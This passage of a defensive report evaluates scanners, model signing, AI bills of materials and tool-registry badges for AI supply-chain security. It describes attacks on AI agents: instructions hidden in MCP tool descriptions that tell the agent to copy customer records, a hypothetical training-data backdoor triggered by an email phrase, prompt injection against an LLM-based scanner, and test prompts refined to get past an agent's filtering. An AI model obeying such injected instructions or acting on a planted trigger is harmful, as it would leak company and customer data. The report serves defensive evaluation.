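4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether it looks like the normal rebuilding of a model.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates they report exclude files that a scanner failed to read. The counts of malicious models below, calculated from the paper's coverage figures and error rates, show those failures separately.

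| Scanner | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models caught | Malicious models missed | Malicious models with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 76 | 7 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 85 | 0 | 7 |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 82 | 1 | 9 |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 92 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports that ModelScan missed 7 of the 83 malicious models it could read, a miss rate of 8.4%. If an engineer loaded every file that ModelScan didn't flag, 16 of the 92 malicious models (17%) would get through. Rejecting the files that ModelScan couldn't read would stop nine of those 16, but would also block about 209 harmless models.

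Fickling's detection rate means little because it also flagged so many harmless models. The test used Fickling's default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python functions. Kellas and colleagues note that Fickling also has hand-written allowlists for some machine-learning libraries, which might do better.

DITTO was tested on its own benchmark, and the choice of files probably favoured it. Nine of the attacks were of types chosen because existing scanners handled them badly. PickleScan caught all 83 other attacks, so apart from those nine, DITTO's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. Even that advantage may be smaller on a typical set of models, because 706 of the benchmark's harmless files were ones that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe or had no valid scan result for.

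False alarms are a problem in practice. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle models in the survey of recent repositories. It labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" models manually and found that all were harmless.

The language model is the least predictable part of DITTO. The main results came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, although these were demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also hide a prompt injection in the file. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this kind, but one test is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

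DITTO takes about four seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners. That delay matters little to a company that downloads a few models a year. The company should still choose a safetensors version if one exists, and otherwise try the weights-only mode. If the model won't load that way, the engineers can scan the file and load it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

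### Signing a model step by step

A file that contains no hidden code may still be the wrong file. For example, someone who broke into the publisher's repository account could replace the model with one that has different parameters. Model signing lets the company detect the change.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The foundation also offers a command-line tool and a Python library that sign and verify models as follows:

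1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the parameters and settings. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature separately, leaving the model files unchanged.
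4. After downloading everything, the company's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
5. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

Signing the manifest instead of each file shows that the files belong together. It also lets a user who needs only the safetensors version check those files alone.

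Checking the publisher's identity is essential because an attacker can use their own key to put a valid signature on a malicious model. IBM, for instance, tells users of its Granite models which email address the signature must carry. A company downloading a model should get this information from the publisher rather than from the download page, which an attacker might have changed.

Private keys can leak, so OMS also supports Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity such as an email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires.

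*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it. The second check would detect changes to the file on the company's own server. Publishers have made more progress than users. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, though IBM calls its own model signing experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when servers download models is still a manual task.

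A signature can cover more than the files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- An integrity claim gives the hash of the model.
- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it.
- A property claim states something about the model, such as its score on a test.

The CoSAI paper sets out three levels of maturity. Organisations begin by signing individual models, then link the signatures of a base model and the models derived from it, and finally use signed claims to decide automatically which models may run. At every level, a signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. If a publisher lies about its training data, the signature will still be valid. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a publisher once they discover the lie.

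### When the signed file is not the one in use

People who run a language model on their own computers often use a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes this version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the publisher's signature covers only the original files.

The person who made the quantized file can sign it too, but the signature doesn't prove that they converted the original faithfully. To confirm that, someone has to repeat the conversion and check that the result has the same hash. The exact result depends on the conversion settings, the software and even the type of processor.

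Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable model files. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the GGUF format has no field for details of the computing environment.

The problem looks fixable. In a trial on four repositories, researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight target files exactly on one common type of processor. If publishers recorded these settings, outsiders could check many conversions.

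### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Companies already keep such lists for ordinary software so they can find which of their systems contain a component when someone discovers a flaw in it.

Models flagged as vulnerable also spread through reuse. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 of them and found references to some in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had also used 136 of the flagged models as the starting point for 419 others. Many flags may be false alarms, but a company using one of the 419 would want to know about the flagged model behind it, which a complete AIBOM would list.

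The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX 3.0 covers AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes their core capabilities as comparable, so a company can reasonably choose the one its existing software supports.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* illustrates the format with Qwen-7B, a language model. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. It also identifies the exact revision of the repository, which matters because a publisher can change the files without changing the model's name. Other fields cover training data, known limitations and energy use.

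In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended a set of minimum elements for an AIBOM. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### What the OWASP generator found

OWASP's AIBOM Generator is an open-source tool that produces CycloneDX records for models on Hugging Face. A user enters a model's name, and the tool collects information from its repository, including the model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model. It then gives the record a completeness score out of 100:

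Score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ total fields) × weight

The sum covers five categories of information, and P is a penalty factor that lowers the score if important fields are missing.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran the generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.3.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
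|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and penalties account for the rest of the difference. Even the worst-documented model scored 46.6, because every record earns points for fields such as its own serial number and format version, which contain no information about the model. The average of 54 is therefore much closer to the bottom of the actual range than it would be if scores started at zero.

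The missing information is often what a security team would need. Only 39% of the records named any datasets. Almost all had something in the description field, but just 211 of the 97,940 contained a meaningful description.

The generator may cause some of the gaps. Two metadata fields were empty in every record, so it probably cannot fill them from Hugging Face. It may also miss facts that publishers write in ordinary prose. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that is meant to address this by combining records from the development process with text that a language model extracts or writes. This could fill more fields, but someone would need to check the language model's text.

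A high score wouldn't show that a record is accurate either, because a publisher earns the same points for naming the wrong dataset as for naming the right one.

### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose an attacker poisons a publisher's training data to give the model a backdoor that makes it treat the sender of any email containing a certain phrase as a company's finance director. Unaware of the backdoor, the publisher releases the model in safetensors format with a valid signature and a complete AIBOM. The company downloads this release and a quantized version that someone has reproduced from the original.

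| Check | Result | What it proves about this model |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Safetensors | Loading the parameters doesn't run hidden pickle code |
| Model-file scanner | Nothing found | The scanner recognised no dangerous loading instructions |
| Signature | Valid | The files are the ones the publisher signed |
| AIBOM | Complete | The publisher filled in every field |
| Repeated quantization | Exact match | The smaller file is a faithful conversion of the original, including its backdoor |

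All these results are correct, but the model is still dangerous. Its harmful behaviour comes from its parameters, which are ordinary numbers, and none of these checks examines what the parameters make the model do. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoored parameters from the threats that PickleBall addresses. CoSAI warns that signing doesn't guarantee a model's robustness and that publishers must also test their models.

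Signing the model earlier, at the end of training, would not have helped because the attacker had already changed the data. Such a signature can expose tampering between training and publication. A signed hash of the dataset would help only if the attacker changed the data after the publisher computed the hash.

If someone later discovers the poisoning, the company could search its AIBOMs for every model trained on that dataset and use the hashes in the signed manifest to confirm which files it has. The AIBOM should identify the exact version of the dataset, because a name alone would not show whether the publisher used the data before or after the attacker changed it.

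Before then, the company's best chance of finding the backdoor is to test the model's behaviour, but a test will probably miss it unless the prompts happen to include the phrase. Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the damage from both prompt injection and undiscovered backdoors.

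## Scanners for agent tools and skills

The company's assistant uses two pieces of outside software besides its model: an MCP server that connects it to an expenses tool, and an expenses skill from the internet that an employee added. Both contain text that the model may follow as instructions. Developers have built scanners for both kinds of package, but in tests published in 2026, most of these scanners missed the majority of attacks, flagged a large share of harmless packages, or did both.

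### How tools and skills reach the model

An agent finds out what an MCP server offers by requesting its tool list, or manifest. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a tool named "get_weather" has a description explaining that it gets current weather information. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool for the user's request. The model then writes the inputs, and the server runs the tool's code and returns the result.

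The server's operator writes the tool descriptions, but the model reads them as trusted context. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) identifies this as the root of several kinds of attack. For example, the expenses tool's description could include an instruction to copy customer records into the notes field of every claim, and the model might comply. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires client software to treat a tool's annotations (labels such as "read-only") as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The company still has to decide which servers to trust.

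A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent loads the full instructions when the skill's description looks useful for the task, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Many skills contain no scripts. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found scripts in 44% of those on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and in 12% to 16% of those from each of their three other sources. An antivirus program has little to examine in a skill that is only written instructions.

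Skills also have the usual problems of a software supply chain. Holzbauer and colleagues found that registries still pointed to 121 skills in seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could take over. Koc and colleagues cite an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones, including some that stole passwords.

### What scanners inspect

The table shows the main kinds of material that scanners for tools and skills examine.

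| Material inspected | Example | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Cisco MCP Scanner | Hidden instructions in descriptions | Harmful code behind an innocent description |
| Source code | VIPER-MCP | Coding flaws that an attacker can exploit | Harmful instructions in ordinary language |
| Bundled files | VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines | Known malware | New attacks and written instructions |
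| Skill instructions | Nvidia's SkillSpector | Excessive access, possible data leaks | What the agent does in practice |
| Behaviour at run time | Falco, a rule engine for Linux systems | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Harm that appears only in the agent's text |

Some scanners combine several methods. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that Cisco MCP Scanner, for example, uses both fixed rules and semantic analysis. A company can run it offline without a language model, which keeps its data in-house but leaves only the fixed rules. Test results for one configuration of a scanner therefore may not hold for another.

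### Code analysis compared with reading descriptions

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to find coding flaws that let an attacker misuse an honest developer's tool. They found one in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer. One of bytebot's tools saves a file to a path that the agent supplies, and its code inserts the path into a command that runs with administrator rights. This flaw isn't apparent from the tool's description. An attacker who gets the agent to supply a path containing a second command can take control of the container in which bytebot runs.

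VIPER-MCP works in two stages:

1. It traces the tool's inputs through the source code and reports any that can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without an adequate check.
2. A language model writes prompts intended to trigger the flaw through an agent. VIPER-MCP watches whether the attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation and revises the prompts that fail.

The second stage is necessary because agents often alter suspicious inputs. In one case, the agent kept rewriting the characters that made an attack work, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to get them through.

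The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers in which two experts had found no such flaws. They turned on the language-model judge in Cisco's scanner and used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Scanner | Evidence it relied on | Vulnerable servers caught | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | Agents' attempts to attack the server | 47 (36.2%) | 56 (43.1%) |
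| Cisco MCP Scanner | Mainly tool descriptions and server metadata | 35 (26.9%) | 32 (24.6%) |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code, then test attacks | 120 (92.3%) | 0 |

Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable servers hardly more often than harmless ones. Many useful tools need dangerous abilities, such as reading files and running commands, and the scanner's judge treated these tools as unsafe even when those abilities were justified. The judge also could not detect flaws in the code.

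The comparison favours VIPER-MCP in two ways. It had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it caught all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%, which is still far better than its rivals. The test also covered only flaws in handling inputs, whereas Cisco's scanner mainly looks for malicious descriptions. VIPER-MCP's three classes of flaw don't cover deliberately malicious behaviour such as an expenses tool written to copy customer records.

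A tool's description can misstate what its code does even when nobody intends harm. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found that 775 (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. The study suggests that shared templates and development habits may explain why these mismatches cluster within a server.

### An offline scanner and a runtime rule engine

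*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on deliberate attacks. The researchers recorded 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container. Each recording includes the tool list, the agent's transcript and its system calls. System calls are requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start programs or connect to a network. For some of the attacks, the researchers added malicious changes to 31 real MCP servers.

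A test of Cisco MCP Scanner 4.8.1 covered 1,871 sessions with MCP servers, and an attack had taken effect in 731 of them. The scanner ran in offline mode with all ten of its rule sets but no language model. It caught 15.9% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 16.3%, so its alerts gave almost no information about which sessions were under attack.

Part of the problem was that the rules search for phrases from published attacks, and the researchers had paraphrased them. Switching on the language model might have helped with that. But 52 of the 82 malicious server versions had exactly the same tool list as the honest version, so no scanner that reads only the tool list could have caught them.

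The 16.3% probably overstates how often the scanner flags honest servers, because the researchers also counted sessions as negative if a server contained a malicious change that never took effect. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in one of those sessions, they counted it as a false alarm.

Falco, by contrast, flagged every session, malicious or harmless, when King and colleagues adapted its default rules to their recordings. The rules treat starting a shell, reading certain system files or writing hidden temporary files as suspicious on a server. The agent in this study, Anthropic's Claude command-line program, did all three during normal work. Falco's defaults would therefore raise alerts constantly, though a company could write rules for its own agent.

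### Skill scanners that see only the instructions

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public datasets into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They tested three scanners without language models, and only on the SKILL.md files, not the scripts that some skills include. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that counts words.

The table shows two test sets. The first is a random fifth of the benchmark, and the second is skills from three datasets that the researchers kept out of the classifier's training. The scanners had no training in either case.

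| Scanner and alert threshold | Random set: malicious caught | Random set: harmless flagged | Separate datasets: malicious caught | Separate datasets: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, high or critical severity | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, "do not install" verdict | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify, medium severity or above | 55.3% | 42.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
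| Word-counting classifier | 96.5% | 9.4% | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the malicious skills. SkillFortify caught over half of the malicious skills in the random set but also flagged 42.1% of the harmless ones. On the separate datasets, it flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones. The classifier appeared excellent until it was tested on harmless skills in an unfamiliar style, where it raised false alarms much as PIGuard does on agents' tool outputs.

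Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector still missed most malicious skills at lower reporting thresholds. On the whole benchmark, Cisco's scanner caught 12.7% of them when it also reported medium-severity findings, and SkillSpector caught 15.1% when it also reported cautions. Their false-positive rates rose to 2.5% and 4.2%.

The researchers tested stripped-down versions of the scanners. They ran SkillSpector without the language model it normally uses to analyse instructions, and Cisco's scanner with an older version of a software library than it requires. All three scanners might have found more in complete skill packages. Two datasets supplied about four-fifths of the malicious records, and both include attacks that researchers constructed, so the catch rates may not hold for the skills that criminals publish. Still, the test shows that a company gets very little protection from running Cisco's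 scanner or SkillSpector this way.

### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub displays results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that searches for suspicious patterns in code and text, and VirusTotal. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results for the 61,990 skills that all three had covered in June 2026. The results differed for 23,702 of them, or 38%. All three scanners flagged just 446 skills, while the language-model scanner was the only one to flag another 15,874.

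To measure how often each scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from a pool of 276, and two reviewers examined them without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers decided a skill should be flagged if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, such as a threat to privacy or finances. They then discussed their disagreements. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the full pool.

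| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Acceptable skills that it flagged | Share of its flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Pattern search | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review and that at least one scanner flagged roughly 70 of those, or 65%. Combining the scanners therefore catches barely more of the skills that need review than the language-model scanner does alone, while it raises the share of acceptable skills flagged from 19% to about 31%.

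The pool is a weak basis for estimates about the whole registry. It includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, so it leaves out any added or updated since then. The measured size of the disagreement is more reliable because it comes from all 61,990 skills.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, found similar disagreement in an earlier snapshot of the same registry, which they consider expected because the scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry's final review classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills classified as suspicious. These results are consistent with VirusTotal detecting malware and SkillSpector detecting risky instructions. However, a language model conducted the final review using the scanners' results, so its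 verdicts can't independently confirm that either scanner was correct.

### Disagreement about what counts as malicious

Registries flag 6% of skills on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. They suspected that many flags were false alarms, so they checked 2,887 flagged cases against the GitHub projects the skills came from. A skill that runs commands on remote servers, for example, looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious after the check.

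The gap between that figure and Xiong and Zhang's audit makes sense because the two studies asked different questions. Holzbauer and colleagues asked whether a skill fitted its project, while the human reviewers asked whether it raised a concern worth investigating. A backup skill that uploads a folder to an outside service may do what its project promises, but a company with customer records in that folder would want to know about the upload. A skill that fits its project can also be malicious, because an attacker can write a convincing project around it.

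Even datasets built for testing scanners contain conflicting labels. Wang and colleagues found 34 skill texts labeled malicious in one record and harmless in another, and excluded them all. One text, for a spreadsheet skill, appeared in two harmless and two malicious test cases from the same dataset. Both labels may have been reasonable, since they could describe the whole test setup, but a scanner that sees only the text can't match both.

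### What layered and behavioural checks recover

Defenders of scanning reply that nobody should rely on one scanner, and that checks on behaviour can catch what a description hides. The best evidence for this comes from King and colleagues, who trained detectors on recorded sessions. One detector, a fine-tuned Llama model that used only a summary of system calls, caught 98.1% of the attacks on MCP servers, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. It caught 602 of the 615 attacks that Cisco's offline scanner had missed.

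Those figures come from attacks of the same kinds as the training examples. When the researchers tested the model on other kinds of attack, it ranked a random malicious session above a random negative one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 76% after they hid network addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained the model. All the simulated thefts used addresses reserved for testing, so the model may have learned partly from laboratory details that a real attacker would not reproduce. The size of this effect is uncertain because hiding the addresses also removed legitimate clues about where data went.

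The detectors have a practical limitation as well. They judge a session after it has finished, when the customer records may already be gone.

A gate that checks each action before the agent carries it out can prevent the harm. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes one. When an agent followed 39 real skills in an isolated environment, only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in the skills' documentation, so even a careful reading of a skill gives an incomplete picture of what an agent will do with it. In a further test of 53 skills that had passed their scans but documented a risky action, the agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped all of them. This is a small test by the gate's own developers, but it shows that a gate can use evidence that isn't available to a scan before installation.

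Live testing can also find flaws in servers whose code the tester can't see. Padilla tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, some of which gave access to databases. However, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of measurement had disappeared three days later.

Combining checks helps most when they use different evidence. Adding a record of system calls to a scan of the tool list reveals actions that no description mentions, whereas adding two more scanners to ClawHub's language-model scanner mostly added false alarms in Xiong and Zhang's pool. Scanning packages one at a time also misses risks that come from combinations of tools. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. For example, a tool that reads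 customer records may be safe on its own but risky when the assistant also has a tool that sends email.

### What a "scanned" badge can justify

A registry's badge can show that a particular scanner, in a particular configuration, examined a particular version of a skill and reported nothing above its threshold, but not that the skill is safe. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports 705 skills on ClawHub that three scanners and the registry's own review had all rated clean, although each contained instructions for an action that many operators forbid. The scanners hadn't necessarily failed, because a company's own rules may be stricter than any general test for malice.

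The badge may also be out of date. ClawHub hosts its own copies of skills, but Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to outside repositories, where the owner can change the files after a scan. A hash of the scanned files would let the company confirm that it is installing the version that was scanned. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show each scanner's name, version and scope, and keep failed or inconclusive scans visible instead of merging all results into one badge.

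Registries could also publish error rates. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked its MCP scanner before using it to estimate how common various flaws were. One person labelled 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Of 42 warnings about software dependencies without a fixed version, 39 were correct. A badge backed by this kind of check, ideally with more than one reviewer, would let users judge how far to trust a clean result.

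For now, users can't assume that other people have checked a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had no stars or comments, while 85% of the readable skills contained signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network. The company can use a scan to reject obviously bad skills with little effort, but an engineer should still read the expenses skill's instructions and scripts before anyone installs it. The assistant can then run it with access to expense claims but not to the customer database.

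## Judging an open-source tool as a software project

The company's security tools are third-party software, like the expenses skill. A scanner such as garak needs access to the assistant, and a guardrail such as LLM Guard reads the messages that pass through it. A detection score measures how well one version of a tool did on one set of attacks. It doesn't show whether the company may legally use the tool, whether anyone will fix it next year, or whether an attacker could tamper with its next release.

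### Licences, maintainers and reproducible results

A single tool can involve several licences. LLM Guard's code has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Its injection detector is a separate model whose parameters, or weights, have the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. In *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023), Protect AI warns that some of the first version's training data may be restricted to non-commercial use. The newer card lists 22 datasets and labels six of them "No License (public domain)", but a work published without a licence normally remains under copyright and so is not in the public domain.

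The number of contributors is a rough guide to how many people maintain a project. Garak had 99 in May 2026, according to Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, but a contributor may have made only one small change. The number of people who can approve changes and publish releases is more useful. In May 2025, promptfoo's page on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, listed three collaborator accounts. A project with few such people may stall if they leave, but each additional account is another that an attacker could steal.

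A project also needs a private channel for vulnerability reports, since a public report alerts attackers before a fix exists. Microsoft takes reports about PyRIT through its Security Response Center. A record of fixing vulnerabilities quickly would be better evidence than having a channel.

Documentation should explain which settings a tool needs and whether its developers still support it. In May 2026, LLM Guard's page on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, still included the claim that the developers were "constantly improving and updating" it, although the last release was a year old.

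To reproduce a detector's results, outsiders need the test data as well as the code and weights. Protect AI reports 95.25% accuracy for its newer detector on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on, but the model card doesn't identify those datasets. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, a discussion on Hugging Face, timesler asked about the training data, and a developer replied that Protect AI balances transparency against confidentiality. Researchers can test the detector on their own examples, as Liu did, but without the datasets they can't repeat Protect AI's test or train the same model again.

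### What OpenSSF Scorecard measures

OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing format, publishes a free program called Scorecard that examines a project's code repository. It has 18 established checks and one experimental one. Each check produces a score from 0 to 10, and Scorecard combines them into a weighted average:

Aggregate score = Σ (weight × check score) ÷ Σ weights

A critical risk has a weight of 10, a high risk 7.5, a medium risk 5 and a low risk 2.5. The checks cover only part of what a company needs to know.

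| Question | Related checks (weight) | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| May the company use it? | License (2.5) | Whether the terms suit the company, and the licence of separate model weights |
| Does anyone maintain it? | Maintained (7.5) | Whether the work keeps up with new attacks |
| Does it depend on one organisation? | Contributors (2.5) | How many people can publish a release |
| Are releases genuine? | Signed-Releases (7.5) | Whether the signed code is harmless |
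| Do developers handle flaws well? | Security-Policy (5), Vulnerabilities (7.5) | How quickly they respond to a report |
| Could an attacker alter a release? | Dangerous-Workflow (10), Token-Permissions (7.5), Pinned-Dependencies (5) | Whether maintainers protect their accounts with a second login step |

Scorecard can't check for two-factor authentication because GitHub and GitLab, which host the code, keep that information private. It also doesn't check documentation quality, whether results are reproducible, or how well a security tool detects attacks.

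The aggregate score can be high even when a project has a serious problem. A project that scored 10 on 17 checks and 0 for maintenance would get 9.3 overall. OpenSSF warns that the aggregate doesn't show what a project is or isn't doing, and that scores change when the developers revise the checks. A sample project in OpenSSF's documentation has an aggregate of 7.9 despite six scores of 0 and a 1 for maintenance. With the current weights, the same results average about 5.4, so the sample probably comes from an older version of Scorecard.

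Looking at individual results is safer, such as whether the owner has archived the repository, which makes it read-only and usually means that development has stopped. OpenSSF publishes weekly results for a million projects, but they leave out three checks, including Contributors, because running them at that scale takes too many resources. A company that wants those checks can run Scorecard itself.

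Other automated ratings have similar gaps. In May 2026, the package index DepScope listed LLM Guard as safe to use. Its entry showed no known vulnerabilities and full marks for security, but only 10 out of 25 for maintenance. Two months later, the owner archived the project.

### The state of four projects

Garak and PyRIT were both under active development in early December 2026. Promptfoo's development continued after a change of owner, while LLM Guard's stopped.

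| Project | Owner | Code licence | Releases and activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Apache 2.0 | 0.14.0 in February 2026; 0.18.0 current on 5 December |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 0.11.0 in February 2026; 1.2.1 current on 4 December |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.120.12 in January 2026; code changes continued until at least August |
| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks, through Protect AI | MIT | 0.3.16 in May 2025; archived in July 2026 |

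The current version numbers for garak and Microsoft's PyRIT come from their PyPI pages, and the February ones come from their AppSec Santa entries. An August copy of the promptfoo repository had about 500 more commits than the original had in April.

Neither garak's nor PyRIT's current release has a provenance record on PyPI, which would let users verify how the developers built or published the files. PyPI provides a hash for each file, but it would also provide a matching hash for a malicious file uploaded by an attacker.

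An archived repository may mean that a project has moved rather than been abandoned. Microsoft moved PyRIT from its Azure account on GitHub to its main one, according to a notice reproduced by ecosyste.ms. The personal site idvorkin-ai-tools reports that the old repository became read-only in March 2026.

### What happened to the code after acquisitions

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, and by April the project's own page described it as part of OpenAI. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to continue the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo, the founders of the 23-person company, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that promptfoo will keep supporting a range of model providers.

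That promise matters because promptfoo lets users compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'. By August there was no sign that OpenAI had closed the code, but five months is a short time to judge a change of owner. The MIT licence lets other developers keep developing the versions already published, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to release future versions on the same terms or keep improving support for rival models.

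LLM Guard fared worse. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, acquired its developer, Protect AI. *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that development then slowed and that the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Its author, Ben, works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but AppSec Santa confirms that the repository is archived. The acquisition may have caused the decline, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

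The code remains available, and developers have started a fork, a separate version that the licence allows anyone to create. They promise active maintenance on the fork's page, *LLM Guard Rails*. They can repair the code, but they would need their own training data to replace the injection detector. Ben also points out that a fork without people to maintain it has the same problems as the archived original.

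Many users seem not to have noticed that development had slowed. In June 2026, more than a year after LLM Guard's last release, the Python download tracker Pepy counted 269,747 downloads of the tool in 30 days. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so it probably had far fewer users.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications reach more than 100 model providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI. They stole credentials and could spread to the server clusters that run companies' applications, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

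Accounts differ on how long users were exposed. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives an upload time of 10:39 UTC and says PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38, almost three hours later. A company that had installed either version had to assume its passwords and keys had leaked, replace them, and check its servers for anything the attackers had left behind. Users also got no new releases for six days while LiteLLM's developers reviewed and rebuilt their release process.

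LiteLLM's developers believed the attack had come through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process, according to a notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its software instead of fetching the newest ones.

The incident also matters when choosing a scanner. Garak can reach models through LiteLLM, and PyRIT has an optional LiteLLM adapter, so an engineer who installs a testing tool may also install a gateway. The company should run its scanner on a separate machine with keys made only for testing. An attacker who compromises the scanner or one of its dependencies will then have much less to steal.

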